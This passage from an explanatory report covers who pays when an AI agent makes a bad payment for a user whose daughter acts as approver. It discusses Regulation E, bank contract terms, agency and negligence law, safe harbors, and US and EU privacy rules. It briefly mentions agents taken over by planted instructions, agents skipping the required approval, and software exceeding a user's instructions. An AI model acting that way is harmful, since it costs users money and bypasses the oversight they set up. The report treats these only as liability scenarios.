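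The mother can answer that the thief started the transfer and that she gave him no access. The CFPB counts a payment as unauthorized when a criminal hacks into a customer's phone and uses her mobile wallet. Taking over the mother's agent with planted instructions is arguably similar. Her argument is weaker if the agent paid a forged invoice by mistake, because then it was doing the job she gave it, only badly.

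Banks have begun to assign liability for AI agents' transactions in their contracts. Since November 24, 2026, Wells Fargo's terms have treated an outside agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you," according to Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. Citi's new terms also make customers responsible when someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that several of these banks are building their own AI assistants, so they may have a commercial reason to discourage customers from using anyone else's.

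A contract can't take away a customer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the CFPB considers any agreement that tries to do so a violation of the act. Its examples of unauthorized transfers include a payment by a criminal who hacked a company the customer had shared her account details with. If a thief stole the mother's login from her agent's provider in this way, Citi's clause would probably fail. Wells Fargo's clause seems more likely to hold up when a working agent makes an ordinary mistake, because the customer may have given the agent authority to pay.

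Regulators are examining banks' liability policies for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* see potential for litigation. No court or regulator appears to have decided yet how Regulation E applies to a payment like the mother's.

### Whether the daughter's approval weakens a refund claim

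This question also appears to be unsettled. The wording of Regulation E favors the mother if a thief used her phone and her daughter carelessly approved the transfer. The thief had no authority from the mother, and a daughter who can only veto payments couldn't give him any. It would also be odd if the mother could lose her refund through her daughter's carelessness when she can't lose it through her own.

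The approval could do more harm when the dispute is about what the mother wanted. If she says her agent misunderstood her, the bank can point out that her daughter looked at the payment and accepted it. If the mother signed a form allowing her daughter to "authorize payments on my behalf," the bank has a fair argument that the daughter's approval gave the payment actual authority. The form should instead give the daughter only the power to object, and the button on her phone could read "I don't object."

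The mother's claim is weaker still if her daughter also has her login. Under Wells Fargo's new terms, summarized in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, customers are responsible for what anyone they give access to does in their accounts.

A contact can also help a customer get a refund by reporting an unauthorized transfer on the customer's behalf. Benton notes that such a report counts, though the bank may ask for documents. A daughter who notices a theft while her mother is in hospital can report it before the thief takes more.

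### What agency law asks of a volunteer

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. She must follow instructions, take reasonable care, put the other person's interests before her own, and account for any money she handles. Unpaid agents have these duties too, but courts consider an agent's skills and circumstances, so they would expect less of a daughter than of an accountant.

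A daughter who can release payments on her own clearly fits this definition, but one who can only veto them fits it badly. She makes no payments or contracts for her mother, and her veto is useful because her mother can't order her to approve. Still, she accepted a role meant to protect her mother, and a court might decide that it came with some duty of care. No court seems to have ruled on anyone in her position.

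If agency law doesn't apply, the mother could still sue her daughter for negligence. American courts are generally reluctant to make one person pay for another's purely financial loss when the two have no contract or special relationship. They are more willing to award damages when someone takes on the job of protecting another person and carelessly causes physical harm. The daughter may therefore run a greater legal risk by ignoring a request to refill her mother's heart medicine than by approving a forged $9,000 invoice.

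### Safe harbors for firms and for contacts

Rule 2165, which lets brokerages hold suspicious payments by older customers, includes a safe harbor, a provision that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. If a firm reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the mother and follows the rule's procedures, FINRA won't treat the hold as a breach of certain of its other rules, such as the ban on misusing customers' money. The firm keeps this protection even if the roofer turns out to be real, but it isn't protected for any payment it blocks without that belief, such as the electricity bill.

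The safe harbor doesn't stop the mother from suing the firm. Firms rely on state laws, such as those based on NASAA's model, for protection against lawsuits. FINRA acknowledges that a firm may also face complaints and legal action if it could have used the proposed speed bump but didn't.

FINRA's safe harbor covers brokerages and their staff, and nothing similar appears to protect an unpaid contact. The federal Volunteer Protection Act covers people who volunteer for nonprofits and government bodies, so it might help a charity's volunteer approver but not a daughter who approves actions for her parent. OpenAI tells trusted contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping someone safe, which may reassure them but doesn't give them legal immunity.

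The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which many states have adopted, is a better model. It lets a person excuse whoever holds her power of attorney from liability for mistakes, but not for acts involving dishonesty, improper motives or reckless indifference. An AI company could offer the same wording when a user names a contact. This would protect a daughter who believed a convincing forgery, but not one who demanded her mother's car in exchange for an approval.

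Without such protection, contacts would have a reason to refuse too often. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the roof payment is fraudulent, and that delaying an honest payment means spending $100 on a tarpaulin. Approving has an expected cost of $45 and refusing $99.50, so the daughter should approve. But if she had to repay her mother for a fraud and owed nothing for a wrong refusal, refusing would save her an expected $45.

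### Proof of authorization and bad purchases

Signed payment mandates record what a user allowed her agent to buy. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that a signature can't show that the agent understood her wishes or acted in her interest, and that no rule determines who should bear the loss if it didn't. For example, an agent with a $5,000 vacation budget might book nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, even though the user authorized every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

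A daughter's approval has the same limit. It puts a second person's consent on record, which may make the payment look even more properly authorized, but it gives her mother no remedy if the roofer does terrible work.

The AI AGENT Act, the Senate bill on delegated authority, would improve the records but wouldn't settle who pays. It would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but Fortune notes that it wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the user's instructions to the shop's and payment company's records.

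Wagman suggests deciding in advance who pays, for example whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something like this when it made companies that hadn't adopted chip cards pay for certain counterfeit fraud. On the same principle, an AI company whose agent skipped the daughter's approval should pay for the resulting loss, because the company could easily have prevented it. The principle is less clear about who should pay when the agent asked her properly and she approved a convincing forgery.

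At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney also argued that AI companies should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). In Zhang and Xu's economic model, agent providers invest too little in safety because they don't bear all the costs of unsafe agents, which supports the attorney's argument. But software companies usually limit their liability in their terms, so a user who sued one might recover very little.

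Users can limit their losses without waiting for the law. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on advice to give an agent its own checking account with a limited balance. If that account holds $1,000, the agent can't send a thief $9,000 from it, no matter who approves the transfer. The same article names American Express as the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI, though this wouldn't help with a bank transfer to a roofer.

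### Why a company may have to pay

Regulation E covers only personal accounts, so Hill Roofing can't rely on it if a clerk's agent pays a thief. Under state laws based on the Uniform Commercial Code, a business generally bears the loss from a transfer if its bank followed, in good faith, a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. The company can discipline the clerk or the manager who approved the payment, but employers normally absorb the cost of their staff's honest mistakes.

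Turning down a second approver can count against a company. In 2010, thieves used malware to send $440,000 from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri real estate services company. Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered it a system in which two employees had to approve each payment, and the company had declined in writing. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that Choice Escrow had to bear the loss. It is unknown whether a court would treat a company that let one clerk's agent enter and release payments the same way, but the case suggests a risk.

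### How much an approver needs to know

A contact can't judge a payment without learning something about it, and a payee's name alone can reveal a lot. A payment to a cancer clinic suggests illness, and one to a collection agency suggests debt. A deposit to a divorce lawyer can reveal a plan to leave a partner. A company can show the contact more or less:

| Approach | What the daughter sees | What she can do with it | What it may reveal |
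|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The invoice, related emails and account balance | Check the details herself | Much of her mother's life, and that of people who wrote to her |
| Limited summary | The amount, the payee and whether the payee is new | Call the payee or question the amount | Illness, debts or legal plans, through the payee's name |
| Risk label | "Unusually large transfer" | Call her mother | Only that a large payment is waiting |

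Withholding details from an approver to protect the user's privacy can lead to worse decisions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description approved more unsafe requests than those who saw the full details. However, the volunteers couldn't phone the user, as a trusted contact such as a daughter could.

How much detail a contact should see depends on the contact's power. A risk label is enough for a contact who only receives notice, but not for one with a veto. For example, a mother may lie about a payment because a caller has sworn her to secrecy, and a risk label alone would give her daughter no way to check what she says. A daughter with a veto should get the limited summary first and be able to request the invoice, and her mother should see each request.

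Hiding the payee only when a payment is sensitive wouldn't work well. If the daughter normally sees names and one day sees a blank, she knows her mother is hiding something. Exempting whole categories of payment avoids this, because the daughter never gets a message about them.

### Privacy rules in the United States

Federal privacy rules broadly allow financial firms to involve a trusted contact. Regulation S-P, which applies to brokerages, lets them share a customer's information with the customer's consent or to prevent fraud. According to FINRA, the SEC has confirmed that disclosures to trusted contacts under FINRA's rules are consistent with Regulation S-P. Regulation P, which applies to banks, has similar exceptions. A bank could therefore tell the daughter about the $9,000 transfer if her mother had consented, and in some cases of suspected fraud even if she hadn't.

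These rules permit disclosure but don't determine how much a contact needs to see. They also may not apply to the AI company, because it can read the mother's email without being a financial firm. Wells Fargo warns customers that an outside tool's privacy terms govern the information they share with it. For a typical user, the agent's settings and privacy policy may therefore matter more than banking law.

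### Privacy rules in the European Union

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company needs a legal basis, such as the mother's consent, to send her information to her daughter, and it may share only what the purpose requires. That makes it hard to justify sending a whole email thread when the amount and the payee would be enough, especially since the thread also contains other people's information.

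EU law gives health information extra protection, and the company would normally need the mother's explicit consent to share it. In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that this protection also covers information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. A payment to a cancer clinic could qualify even if nobody mentions a diagnosis. A general agreement to "share payment details with my daughter" may not be explicit enough to cover such a payment.

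The GDPR also complicates the delay before a user can remove her contact. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so a mother who withdraws hers can expect the company to stop any sharing that depends on it. But a delay of two or three days protects her only if her daughter, the contact, still hears about payments during that time. The company might instead rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, which the GDPR recognizes, but that isn't enough for sharing health information. It could send the daughter only risk labels until the delay ends, which would still prompt her to call.

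The law does little to control what the daughter does with the information once she has it. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so it generally wouldn't stop her from telling her brother about their mother's debts. An employer has no such exemption. If the clerk's agent reads her calendar and includes a medical appointment in an approval request, the company must justify showing it to the finance manager. The clerk's consent would be a weak justification, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The company would do better to keep the calendar out of the request.
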